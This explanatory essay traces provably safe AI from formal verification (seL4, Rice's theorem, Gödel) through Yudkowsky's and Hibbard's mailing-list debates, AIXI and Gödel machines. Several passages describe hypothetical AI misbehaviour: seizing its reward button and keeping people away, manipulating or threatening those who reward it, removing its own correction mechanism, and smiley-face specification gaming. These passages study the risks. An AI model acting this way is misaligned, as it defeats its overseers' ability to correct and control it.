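# Provably safe AI: how the idea developed from the mailing lists of the early 2000s to the proposals of 2026

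## What a proof about a program can and cannot show

An AI system is provably safe if a mathematical proof shows that it meets a stated safety property under stated assumptions. The idea dates from the early 2000s, when a few people on mailing lists began to argue that nobody should run a very powerful AI without such a proof. Research then turned to pure logic for a period. In the 2020s the idea returned under the name "guaranteed safe AI", backed by government money and specialists in software verification. The central question throughout has been whether anyone can prove that a powerful AI will be safe before switching it on.

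We can learn some of what a proof about a program can and cannot show from results in logic that are decades older than the debate, and some from what people have managed to prove about ordinary software.

### Programs, specifications and proofs

A program is a finite series of written instructions that a computer carries out. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, such as "every number the program outputs lies between 0 and 10". Formal verification means using mathematical logic to prove that a program or design meets its specification, usually with a computer checking the proof.

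Testing cannot replace a proof, because a program can have too many possible inputs to try. A function that takes one 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and a machine testing a billion per second would need more than 580 years to try them all. A proof covers every input at once, much as a school proof about triangles covers triangles that nobody has drawn.

A formal proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, a mechanical procedure can therefore always determine whether a given list is a proof. A program that carries out this procedure, called a proof checker, can be short and simple even when finding the proof took years, so nobody has to trust the person or machine that found it.

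### The seL4 kernel

The standard example of a large verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers completed their main proof in 2009. A kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so one fault in it can undermine everything that runs on top. seL4 is small for a kernel, with 8,700 lines of the programming language C and 600 lines of assembler, the low-level code that addresses the processor directly (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, *seL4*, 2009). The proof was 200,000 lines long, more than twenty for every line of C, or about 3,500 printed pages (Trustworthy Systems, *Proof Statistics*). Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, about 9 of which went into general tools and libraries.

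The team worked with three layers. The top layer was an abstract specification, which describes what each kernel operation does but not how. Below it were a much more detailed specification and then the C code. The team proved that each layer refines the one above it, meaning that for every step the lower layer can take, the upper layer allows a matching step. Most of the labour in the first stage went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are properties that stay true through every step a system takes. One simple invariant is that the "idle thread", the task the processor runs when there is nothing else to run, is always marked as idle.

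The proof shows that the C code behaves as the abstract specification describes. As long as the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop. The mathematical model allows programs running on the kernel to do anything, so the result holds even if they are buggy or malicious. Verification also exposed 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that earlier use of the kernel had exposed.

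Klein and colleagues' proof also depended on the assumptions that the compiler translates C correctly, that the assembler code is right and that the hardware works. They left out about 1,200 lines of boot code, which bring the machine into its starting state. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output on some types of processor, so users there no longer need to trust the compiler. They must still trust the assembler code, the boot code and the hardware. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company whose chief scientist is Gerwin Klein, finished proving for the 64-bit Arm architecture that the kernel stops an application from learning information without authorisation. That result also rests on listed assumptions, and Heiser (2026), another of the kernel's original developers, still qualifies the claim that seL4 is free of bugs with "subject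 to assumptions".

The seL4 project reports that its verified code has had no functional-correctness defects since 2009. Over the same years, its developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about compilers and hardware. These are the project's own figures, but they are what one would expect if the proof prevents errors in the code it covers and not elsewhere.

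Verifying one small kernel took twenty person-years, which made proof seem impractical for most software. Proof now takes much less human work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 software libraries. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report over three million lines of AI-written, machine-checked proof about the messaging app Signal.

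### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

People can verify a kernel, but no single program can verify all other programs. This follows from Alan Turing's work in the 1930s on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Turing proved that no single program answers this question correctly for all programs. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey (1965) published a short proof in a letter to a journal, reconstructing one that Turing had told him in 1953.

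Suppose a program T can examine any program and always correctly return "stops" or "runs forever". Then one could write a program P that applies T to P itself and does the opposite. If T returns "stops", P loops forever. If T returns "runs forever", P stops. Either way T is wrong about P, so no such T can exist.

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral thesis. Rice's theorem states that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's input-output behaviour has a given non-trivial property. "Non-trivial" means only that some programs have the property and others lack it.

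The theorem follows from the halting problem. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it has the property "never outputs a number above 10". To find out whether some program A stops, one could write a new program that runs A, discards A's output, and then outputs 99. If A runs forever, the new program outputs nothing, so it has the property. If A stops, the new program outputs 99 and lacks the property. Checking the new program would therefore show whether A stops. This works for any A, so the checker would solve the halting problem. The same construction works for every other non-trivial property. A program that loops forever without output either has the property or lacks it, and one replaces "output 99" with a program for which the opposite is true.

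If safety depends on what a program outputs, no program can correctly sort all possible programs into safe and unsafe ones.

Turing and Rice ruled out a general method that always gives an answer, and always the right one, for every program. They did not show that any particular safe program lacks a proof of its safety. Klein and colleagues settled a halting question for one program when they proved that every call to the seL4 kernel finishes and returns. They could do this because they had written the kernel with the proof in mind. They banned several features of C that make reasoning difficult, such as jumps to arbitrary points in the code, and allowed interruptions only at a few chosen places. Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, even led a theorem-proving program to a machine-checked proof of the halting theorem by suggesting definitions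 and intermediate steps.

A powerful AI may not be a program that anyone can write in this careful way. That is a claim about AI systems and how people build them, and it needs its own evidence, including from the later papers that apply Rice's theorem directly to AI.

### A checker that may answer "unknown"

Because of Rice's theorem, programmers use checkers that can answer "unknown". A checker is sound if its "yes" and "no" answers are always correct, and incomplete if it returns "unknown" for some programs. The theorem implies that every sound checker for a non-trivial property of program behaviour is either incomplete or runs forever on some programs.

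Suppose the specification is again that every number the program outputs lies between 0 and 10, and suppose the checker calculates a range for each expression in the program that is certain to contain its value. One program reads a whole number x from the user and outputs min(max(x,0),10). The user may type any whole number, so the range for x is all whole numbers. The expression max(x,0) is the larger of x and 0, so its range starts at 0 and has no upper limit. The outer min takes the smaller of that value and 10. Neither is below 0, so the range for the output is 0 to 10. The checker returns "yes", having covered infinitely many inputs in three steps. For a program that always outputs 99, the range is 99 to 99 and the checker returns "no".

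A program that outputs x − x always outputs 0, so it meets the specification. But a checker that tracks only ranges doesn't record that both x's are the same number. It subtracts one unlimited range from another, gets a third unlimited range, and returns "unknown". This failure is specific to that kind of checker, and one that also applied simple algebra would return "yes".

Another example is a program that works through every possible proof in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory on which most of modern mathematics rests. The program outputs 99 if it finds a contradiction, such as a proof that 0 = 1, and otherwise outputs nothing. If ZFC is consistent, as mathematicians generally assume, the program will run forever without output and so meet the specification. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A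 proof that the program never outputs 99 would amount to a proof that ZFC is consistent, so a sound checker that reasons within ZFC cannot return "yes".

Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built such a program as a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, with 7,910 internal states. By October 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, others had reduced the number to 215, so a program need not be enormous to meet this obstacle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, correcting a common misreading of Gödel, notes that the obstacle is always relative to a set of axioms. If the consistency of ZFC is added as an axiom, the proof is easy, but the new axiom must also be taken on trust.

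A cautious user can treat "unknown" as "no" and refuse to run the program. If the specification and the assumptions are right, this policy blocks every unsafe program, but it also blocks some safe ones. A checker that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. A checker's usefulness in practice depends on whether it returns "yes" for the programs people want to run, which Rice's theorem does not settle.

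### Code, specification and world

Everything so far concerns whether the code meets the specification. Later debates often fail to separate this question from whether the specification is what people want and whether the mathematical model matches the world.

Suppose that min(max(x,0),10) sets the hourly dose, in milligrams, on a hospital pump, and the checker has proved that the code meets its specification. If the patient can tolerate only 5 milligrams, the specification is wrong and the proof does not protect the patient. If 10 milligrams is safe but a worn motor delivers twice what the program orders, the code and the specification are correct but the model of the pump is wrong. Rice's theorem has no bearing on either accident, and a perfect checker would not have prevented them.

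The seL4 developers faced both problems. Klein and colleagues imagined a cynic who objects that their proof shows only that the code has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They conceded this, but argued that the abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so people are more likely to get it right. The project still runs tests on verified code, partly to check whether the specification matches what the developers intended.

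The match between the model and the world is even less exact. The proof that seL4 keeps secrets assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak. The seL4 project says this assumption is false, because a program may be able to infer a secret from how long an operation takes, and the proof does not cover timing. The proof remains valid for the channels in the model. The project also mentions cosmic rays, which can randomly change the contents of memory, and concludes that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

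These gaps are fairly narrow for a kernel. Programmers can write down what a kernel should do, and its surroundings are a processor and some memory. An AI that deals with people would need a specification of harm and a model that includes the people. Making proofs easier to produce does not help much with either. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI does this, the bottleneck moves to specification and modelling. They write for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in making this claim, but the seL4 defects, which were all outside the proof, support it.

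### Programs that change themselves

The seL4 proof applies to one fixed version of the kernel's code, and updating the proof when the code changed took a lot of work. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code but broke invariants across the kernel, and Klein and colleagues spent about a person-year repairing the proof, 17% of the original effort.

Many of the people who first asked for a proof of safety expected recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, the improved AI does the same, and so on. A proof about the first version would be of little use unless it carried over to later versions, which nobody has written yet. An agent has goal stability if it keeps the same goals while it learns, rewrites itself or builds successors, though those goals could still be harmful. In verification terms, goal stability would be an invariant that holds even through steps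 that change the system's own code. To preserve its goals, an AI would have to establish that each successor is trustworthy before handing over control. Löb's theorem, which is closely related to Gödel's result on consistency, makes this hard when the AI and its successor reason in the same formal system.

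## Friendly AI before proof: the mailing lists of 2000 to 2003

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the first plans for an AI that would keep its goals while rewriting itself, and they did not rely on proof. He was a self-taught researcher, twenty years old when he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in 2000. He used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way as it improves itself. He developed the idea on public mailing lists, whose archives survive.

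### The Extropians and SL4 lists

The Extropians were a loose movement of people who hoped technology would greatly extend human life and intelligence, and their mailing list covered anything related to that hope. SL4, a list Yudkowsky started in 2000, was about the technological singularity, the point at which AI smarter than people begins to change the world faster than people can follow. Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI at the company Webmind, discussed Friendly AI with Yudkowsky on SL4.

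Many of the people who argued about AI on these lists assumed AIs would recursively improve themselves. Eugene Leitl, whom Atkins (2000) quoted on the Extropians list, expected AIs to enter a self-enhancement process in which "they move on, we stay where we are". Participants disagreed about how such an AI would arise. Leitl (2000) thought people would have to copy the brain or breed programs by artificial evolution, because nobody could write a superintelligence by hand. Yudkowsky wanted to write a "seed AI", a program that could understand and improve its own code.

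They also disagreed about how fast an AI would grow. Goertzel expected it to grow slowly within the human economy. In October 2000 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he hoped to persuade Goertzel that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one. Speed matters because people can watch and correct an AI that rises slowly, but if the rise takes days, whatever the programmers got wrong at the start may be permanent. Much of the later argument about how much certainty to demand returned to this disagreement.

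### "Why would AI want to be friendly?"

In September 2000 an Extropian using the name Zero Powers asked why an AI would want to be friendly to people. He wrote that in its place he would probably find them unworthy of his time. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, answered that a human would feel this way because resentment of exploitation had helped our ancestors, but that an AI would have no such feeling unless something put it there. He added that if all top-level goals are arbitrary, a superintelligence should do what people ask "for lack of anything better to do".

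Michael Lorrey (2000) had more faith in incentives and supervision. He expected an AI to learn how markets work and to trade its help for processing power and autonomy, while oversight systems would "put down" any AI that turned out to be psychopathic. Yudkowsky replied that Lorrey had assumed an AI would want independence without explaining where that desire would come from, and that no overseer could control an AI more intelligent than itself. He thought the matter had to be settled before the AI became superintelligent. "One gets it right the first time", he wrote, by designing an AI that "can be trusted to recover from any mistakes made by the programmers".

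These two demands are compatible because the programmers can be wrong about what is good, as long as the part of the AI that finds and repairs such errors works from the start. But Yudkowsky offered no way to check that it does. Instead, he relied a good deal on the programmers' attitude. He wrote that evening that it was an "engineering necessity" not to treat the AI as an adversary. He reasoned that friendly programmers would tell the AI the truth and honestly want it to understand, which he thought a coherent mind required. He did not expect the AI to repay kindness.

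Two days later another subscriber asked why an AI would bother to exterminate anyone. Yudkowsky agreed that it would have no motive to, but said the danger was that it might see no particular difference between people and other matter, and use people "for spare parts".

### The design in *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky (2001) developed these replies into a nearly book-length design, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which SIAI published that June. He defined Friendly AI by its behaviour, requiring that an AI able to make plans in the real world benefit people and not harm them. He ruled out methods that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because they would fail as the AI improved. As a precaution, he also assumed that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

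The design starts with friendliness as the only top-level goal, or "supergoal". The AI values everything else, including its own survival and improvement, only as far as it expects these to serve friendliness. This was Yudkowsky's answer to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who had worried in 2000 that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, might kill everyone to prevent interference. Yudkowsky dismissed this as a subgoal overriding a supergoal. If friendliness were the supergoal, the AI would have no reason to solve the problem in a way that harmed people. That answer holds only if the programmers have managed to make friendliness the supergoal, which would require them to define it.

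Yudkowsky did not think they could say it correctly in advance. So the AI was to treat its description of friendliness as an approximation to something outside itself, and the programmers' statements as evidence about that thing. Suppose, to make up some numbers, that an AI is 90% sure that a certain action is friendly, and a programmer objects. The AI estimates that programmers object to 5% of friendly actions and 90% of unfriendly ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a new probability of

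(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 1/3.

After the objection, the AI judges that the action is probably unfriendly, which gives it a reason of its own to stop. An AI that took its written goal as final would treat the same objection as an obstacle to achieving it.

This still leaves the AI dependent on its evidence. The programmers may be prejudiced, or may have made an error in the instructions that tell the AI how to learn from them. Yudkowsky's remedy, which he called "causal validity semantics", was for the AI to examine how it came to have its goals. One of SIAI's guidelines, which Hibbard (2003) quotes, asked the AI to model the process that created it and to judge "the validity or invalidity of factors in that causal process". If a line in its goals came from a typing mistake, for instance, the AI could find the mistake, see that the programmer had intended something else, and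 discard the line. In principle it could also discard goals that came from a programmer's bad philosophy.

The seL4 developers had to accept that their proof would carry over any error in the specification. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would notice the error and correct the specification itself. This aim is much more ambitious, and it requires the AI to judge soundly which causes are valid before anyone has defined "valid".

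The last part of the design concerns self-modification. An AI decides whether to change its code as it decides anything else, by predicting the results and judging them by its current goals. If it wants to help people, it will reject a change that removes this goal, because it will predict that the changed version would help them less. In *Re: FAI and SSSM*, posted to SL4 in December 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) pointed out that the same reasoning leads a simpler AI to freeze its goals. If rewards from outside can alter its goals, it will regard the mechanism that alters them as a threat to its current goals and remove it. A Friendly AI would keep its means of correction because its goal refers to something outside itself, and it knows it may be wrong about what that is.

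Schoon (2003), defending the approach on the lists, added that an AI that understood where its values came from could rebuild them after damage or tampering, unlike one whose values were "carved in stone by a programmer".

This argument about what the AI would want doesn't establish that the AI would succeed, because an AI can want to preserve its goals and still misjudge what a change to its code will do. Yudkowsky also proposed tests, including "wisdom tournaments", in which the AI would have to reach friendly decisions in simulation under various handicaps. But he did not ask for a mathematical proof that the goals would survive. The 2001 text does mention software that its designers know to be perfectly reliable, in a passage on "envisioning perfection" that also imagines a telepathic user interface.

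### Hibbard's alternative and the AIXI test

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought Yudkowsky was trying to control the wrong part of the AI. He favoured reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour brings it more reward. In the same SL4 thread, Hibbard (2002) wrote that designers should build machines whose behaviour is "positively reinforced by human happiness" and negatively reinforced by unhappiness. He later compared this to the way a baby's love for its mother begins with simple responses to warmth, milk and smiles and grows into something much richer.

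Yudkowsky objected that a reward learner would delete its own reward mechanism. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had a crude learner in mind. A good one, he said, must solve the "temporal credit assignment problem", which means working out which earlier actions led to a later reward, and for this it needs a model of the world to predict long-term effects. Yudkowsky said he had assumed such a model all along and did not see how it changed anything.

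In early 2003, on another mailing list devoted to artificial general intelligence, Yudkowsky looked for an example that people could not dismiss in this way. He chose AIXI, an idealised agent defined mathematically by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) describes an agent that repeatedly acts and then receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, and gives a program ℓ bits long a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computation. But its definition is complete, so a defender of reward learning cannot promise that some future feature will fix it.

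Suppose people reward AIXI by pressing a button whenever it pleases them. While the agent is weak, pleasing people is the best way to get the button pressed, so its behaviour looks excellent. If it becomes able to press the button itself and keep people away from it, it will do that instead, because it expects more reward. A better model of the world does not prevent this. AIXI weighs every computable explanation of what it sees, so it is very well placed to discover that the reward comes from the button and not from anyone's approval. Yudkowsky called this kind of outcome a silent failure, in which the programmers see only good behaviour until the AI is too powerful to stop.

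Hutter accepted that an intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, but thought AIXI would probably not tamper directly with its own reward, much as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term harm. In 2011 Ring and Orseau analysed agents modelled on AIXI that could alter their own inputs. They found that, under reasonable conditions, an agent that learns from rewards acts exactly like one whose only task is to survive. This gives Hutter's hope only limited support, because the agent avoids harming itself but no longer pursues what its makers wanted.

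Hibbard's proposed AI would read happiness from people's faces, voices and body language instead of relying on a button. In May 2003 Yudkowsky applied the same argument to this proposal. In a message quoted in Hibbard's reply, he wrote that such an AI could satisfy its goal with a euphoric drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard replied that an intelligent AI would learn that happiness consists of things such as family, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. His example shows that a person who responds to simple signals can come to care about what they indicate, but it does not show that a machine that maximises a score for those signals would do the same, and Hibbard gave no mechanism that would make it do so.

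### Undefined terms and public regulation

Hibbard was more convincing as a critic. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) complained that the guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without giving a rigorous standard for them. Their definition of friendliness required the AI to separate what all humans share from what varies between them, and to converge from there on "normative altruism". Only a superintelligence could do that, so the definition could not guide the AI while it was learning to become one. The AI's builders would supply the missing guidance, and Hibbard expected them to be corporations and governments pursuing profit or military power.

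Yudkowsky conceded the point about definitions the next day. He wrote that the theory was "confessedly incomplete", and that a finished one would have to refer only to things that physically exist, information the AI's senses can provide, and computations the AI knows how to perform. He found it "alarming" that he did not yet have one. His goal was closer to what people want than Hibbard's was, but he could not write it down. Hibbard could say what his AI would measure, though that measure could diverge from happiness. He observed that the mannequin argument would count against any definition of values tied to something an AI can sense.

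Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed more about politics. Hibbard wanted a public movement to push for regulation, and when Yudkowsky challenged him to name one enforceable rule, he drafted one. It would require any machine that learns and performs more than a set number of operations per second, perhaps 10<sup>15</sup>, to have human happiness as its only initial value. Powerful chips would go only to inspected computing centres, and designers would have to convince inspectors that their designs complied.

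Yudkowsky denied that a government inspector could tell from a design whether an AI was safe. He also said that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written them. In 2003 he had no proof for a sceptic to check, so an outsider would have had to trust the builders. Hibbard answered that governments already inspect nuclear plants. This is a fair reply to general contempt for officials, but it assumes that somebody knows what a safe design looks like.

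Their disagreement again depended in large part on how quickly AI would improve. Hibbard expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, enough time for laws and inspections. Yudkowsky worried that an AI might improve itself too fast for either.

### What changed in late 2002

By his own later account, Yudkowsky had by the time of these exchanges become much stricter about what someone must know before building an AI. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls that in late 2002 a new understanding of optimisation showed him what the AI he had proposed in 1997 would really have done. He had argued for going ahead at full speed, partly because other projects paid less attention to safety. He now concluded that a project could be more careful than all the others and still not be careful enough. He writes that the only rule that would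 have saved him was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

Yudkowsky wrote this about six years later, and people tend to remember their changes of mind as tidier than they were. But his messages from early 2003 fit the account. He told Goertzel that he had originally expected AI to be hard to get badly wrong, and that he had been mistaken. He now thought nobody should try to build an AI beyond human level without a systematic theory of its morality. Goertzel doubted that anyone knew enough to formulate such a theory, and thought that experiments with real systems would have to come first. He also objected that nothing Yudkowsky had published showed that an AI had no significant chance of turning out well by accident. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that his conclusion rested on theory he had not written down.

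Even then he was not asking for a proof. He told Goertzel that no one could formally prove the risk of silent failure, because it depended on the mistakes that people tend to make. He later proposed that an AI should prove, before each change to its own code, that its goals would survive.

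## The first proposal for a proof, 2004 to 2006

Yudkowsky described such a proof in an online conversation that circulated on SL4 in May 2004. The other speaker, identified in the log only as James, wondered whether a correct starting state for an AI was "even generally decidable", and could not see how to build one that was provably safe. Yudkowsky replied that one would begin with a precisely specified invariant and construct a process that obeys it "deductively (not probabilistically)". The invariant would also apply to whatever the AI builds, so that the AI could prove that any further version of itself obeys it too.

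### An invariant that covers its own successors

The proposal works like mathematical induction. Call the first version of the AI A<sub>0</sub>, the version it writes A<sub>1</sub>, and so on. The programmers prove that A<sub>0</sub> satisfies the invariant, which requires, among other things, that a version hand over control only to a successor it has proved to satisfy the invariant. If A<sub>0</sub>'s proof about A<sub>1</sub> is correct, A<sub>1</sub> satisfies the invariant too, so it will hand over control to A<sub>2</sub> only after the same kind of proof. Nobody has to foresee what A<sub>1000</sub> will look like. But the induction requires each version to trust its successor's proofs, which Löb's theorem makes difficult.

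This answers part of James's worry about decidability. The AI doesn't need to judge every possible successor correctly, because it can discard any design for which it finds no proof.

James asked how anyone could prove that the invariant would constrain the AI correctly in every case. Yudkowsky replied that he thought a mathematical proof could only maintain an invariant about things the AI controls almost deterministically, "such as your own transistors", because the effects of its actions in the outside world are uncertain. One might prove, for example, that every version of the AI chooses the action it expects to do most to cure a disease. The proof would not show that the action works, so the AI could pick the wrong drug, but the next version would still be trying to cure the disease.

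Transistors sometimes fail, so Yudkowsky suggested using redundant parts. Suppose three processors each give a wrong answer once in a million times, and the machine accepts the majority answer. It can accept a wrong answer only if at least two processors fail together, which happens about three times in a trillion if they fail independently. Redundancy would not protect against a design fault that all three share, because they would all make the same mistake. The proof is meant to guard against faults of that kind.

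The tough part, Yudkowsky told James, was to describe an invariant that would make the AI something people recognise as Friendly. James agreed.

### The arithmetic of a billion changes

The argument against relying on a very reliable AI without a proof depends on how often a self-improving AI might change its own code. If each change independently has a probability p of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals survive n changes with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For p = 10<sup>−9</sup>, the chance of survival is about 37% after a billion changes and below 0.005% after ten billion.

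A proof helps because it makes the risks depend on each other. If an AI proves a billion theorems from the same axioms with the same checker, all of them are true if the axioms are true and the checker works. There might be a one-in-a-thousand chance that an axiom is false, but the AI takes that risk once, however many theorems it proves. Random hardware errors still accumulate, though engineers can make them extremely rare. Yudkowsky's example was Eric Drexler's design for a molecular computer part, with a calculated failure probability of 10<sup>−64</sup>. A billion changes at that rate would add up to a risk of 10<sup>−55</sup>.

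The 63% figure depends on the risk being the same at every change. Suppose instead that it is 10<sup>−6</sup> at the first change and halves at each later one. The total risk is then at most

10<sup>−6</sup> × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup>,

however many changes the AI makes. This limit holds whether or not the failures are independent, because the chance that at least one thing goes wrong is never more than the sum of the separate chances. An AI that became better at checking its work with every change might follow such a pattern. Failures can also go together. If the only danger is a single design flaw that would do its damage at the first change, a billion changes are no riskier than one. And an AI that rewrites itself ten times, with a one-in-a-thousand risk each time, has only about a 1% chance of failure.

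So the arithmetic shows that a designer needs some reason to expect the total risk to stay small as the changes accumulate, but not that the reason has to be a proof. The designer can't just hope that later versions will repair earlier mistakes, because the mistake may be in the part of the AI that decides what counts as a mistake.

In 2006, Michael Wilson, who directed research at the company Bitphase AI, argued for proof on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence. He compared it with a hybrid theory, in which designers prove some constraints on the AI's behaviour and then calculate, perhaps with experiments, that it will probably stay friendly. He thought such calculations were hard to extend across self-modification, and that any significant uncertainty would compound until the theory was useless. He also thought people were very prone to serious mistakes when reasoning about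 probabilities, even with formal methods. But if proof turned out to be impossibly difficult, he wrote, designers might have to "downgrade" to probabilistic verification. He regarded every AI of this kind as risky and was comparing levels of risk.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had already described a machine that rewrites its own code only after finding a proof. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms about its hardware, its initial code and whatever its makers know about the environment. Another axiom states its utility function, a formula that scores how well things will go from now on. A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

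The proof searcher generates possible replacements for the machine's software, together with proofs about them. It is looking for a proof that

utility of switching to this replacement now > utility of continuing to search.

When it finds one, the machine runs the replacement, which can overwrite nearly all of the software, including the proof searcher. The machine often doesn't need to calculate either utility exactly. As Schmidhuber pointed out, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the short time it takes to install the change.

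The machine compares each replacement with continuing to search, which includes every replacement the searcher might find later. This prevents it from taking the first small improvement it finds when a much better one is coming. If waiting has the higher expected utility, the inequality is false, and a machine with consistent axioms cannot prove it. Schmidhuber therefore called each rewrite "globally optimal", meaning optimal given the machine's axioms, resources and initial way of searching.

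Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, and that with weak axioms it might never change at all. He also considered the objection that, on an extreme reading of Rice's theorem, only trivial improvements might be provable. He replied that the theorem is about infinite classes of functions, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime.

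None of this shows that the machine is safe for people, because the theorem holds for any formal utility function, including a harmful one. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine gets the most reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, so it proves that it should abandon a slow set-up phase and start pressing. He meant this to show that useful proofs can be short, but it also shows that a provably optimal rewrite can be of no use to anyone.

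The Gödel machine's proofs concern expected results in the world, so they are only as reliable as its axioms about the world. Yudkowsky instead wanted proofs about the AI's own circuits, which need fewer assumptions but guarantee less. A Gödel machine may also delete its proof searcher if it can prove that doing so would improve its expected results, whereas Yudkowsky's invariant would oblige every version of the AI to keep requiring proofs.

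### The four problems of 2005

In January 2005 Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI*, defined friendliness as an invariant that one can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys. An optimizer here is any system that steers events towards a goal. The proof would take for granted the starting code, the starting data and chips that behave as their designer said. He then divided the work into four problems:

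1. Specify a class of invariants for which such a proof is possible.
2. Given one of these invariants, design an optimizer that proves that it follows it.
3. Find a formal way to translate a human intention into an invariant, and to verify the translation.
4. Intend something good.

He allowed the optimizer's proof to be conditional. It might show, for example, that the AI is stable if Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent. The choice of invariants also depends on the translation, because the invariants must express what people intend. The invariant "every output lies between 0 and 10" is easy to work with, but no one could use it to express what humanity wants.

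Yudkowsky used AIXI, Hutter's idealised reward-seeking agent, to show how a design could pass the proof and still fail. Suppose someone built a practical version of AIXI and proved that it would always maximise its "reward channel". By this the programmers mean a big green button attached to the machine. The AI might alter the channel to refer to an internal counter, which it can increase at any time. The altered channel would still fit the formal definition, so the theorem would still be true, but "you would have proved something unhelpful".

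Programmers usually write down a specification and hope that it matches what they have in mind. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to check the match by examining the whole process that had created it, including the programmers' fallible reasoning, and reporting anything that a person would call a mistake. In 2001 he had made a similar proposal, that an AI examine where its goals came from. Now he wanted the method to be part of the formal theory, and he admitted that he was still trying to work out how.

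He expected this check to be less certain than the proof about the code, and suggested a probability of perhaps 90%, against near certainty for the transistors. If there is a 10% chance that the invariant misstates what the programmers meant, there is a 10% chance that the AI will faithfully pursue the wrong goal, even if the proof about the code is flawless. This risk is far larger than the risks that the proof was supposed to remove, though it would not grow with each rewrite, because the AI would keep the same invariant.

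In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) had already proposed a goal for the AI, which was to act on what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together". He illustrated "volition" with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in this sense Fred wants box B. The AI would work out such wishes for humanity as a whole, and would not guess where its predictions became too uncertain. A young AI would leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

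The proposal doesn't require a list of human values, because the invariant refers to people and leaves the AI to work out what they want. The difficulty is then in defining how the AI does this. In the essay, the AI takes its knowledge of Fred's brain, does "something complicated" and produces his volition. An invariant would need an exact definition of that step.

### Smiley faces

Yudkowsky did not think a proof would be enough to make an AI safe. In the 2004 essay he called maintaining an invariant "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". He thought it was harder to choose something good for the AI to do, and hardest to design a framework for invariants that would not automatically kill everyone. One of the easy ways he listed to wipe out humanity was to build an AI that improves itself deductively and perfectly keeps an invariant whose effects its programmers have misunderstood.

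His standard example was an AI whose invariant gives a high value to smiling people. While the AI is young, it can make people smile only by doing things that please them. Once it can rearrange matter on a large scale, it may find that a tiny drawing of a smiley face also counts as a smile, and cover the universe with them. Nothing has corrupted the AI's goals, and every proof that it preserved them is still correct, but it can now satisfy them in a way that its programmers never considered.

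In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky used the example against Hibbard's 2001 plan to have AIs value the happiness they recognise in people's faces and voices. Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had assumed an absurdly poor version of the idea. He wrote that a superintelligence would recognise people at least as well as we do, and that tiny pictures would certainly not fool it. He had also changed the design in 2004 so that the AI would keep learning what human happiness is, and people's agreement would reinforce what it learned.

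Yudkowsky replied that the AI does not read its code and hand it back if it does the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code." A week later he gave a fuller answer, distinguishing telling two things apart from putting them in the right category. Any computer can tell a picture of a smiley face from a photograph of a smiling person, because the pixels differ. But there are a vast number of ways to sort pictures into "good" and "bad", and the pictures do not show which way the programmer wants.

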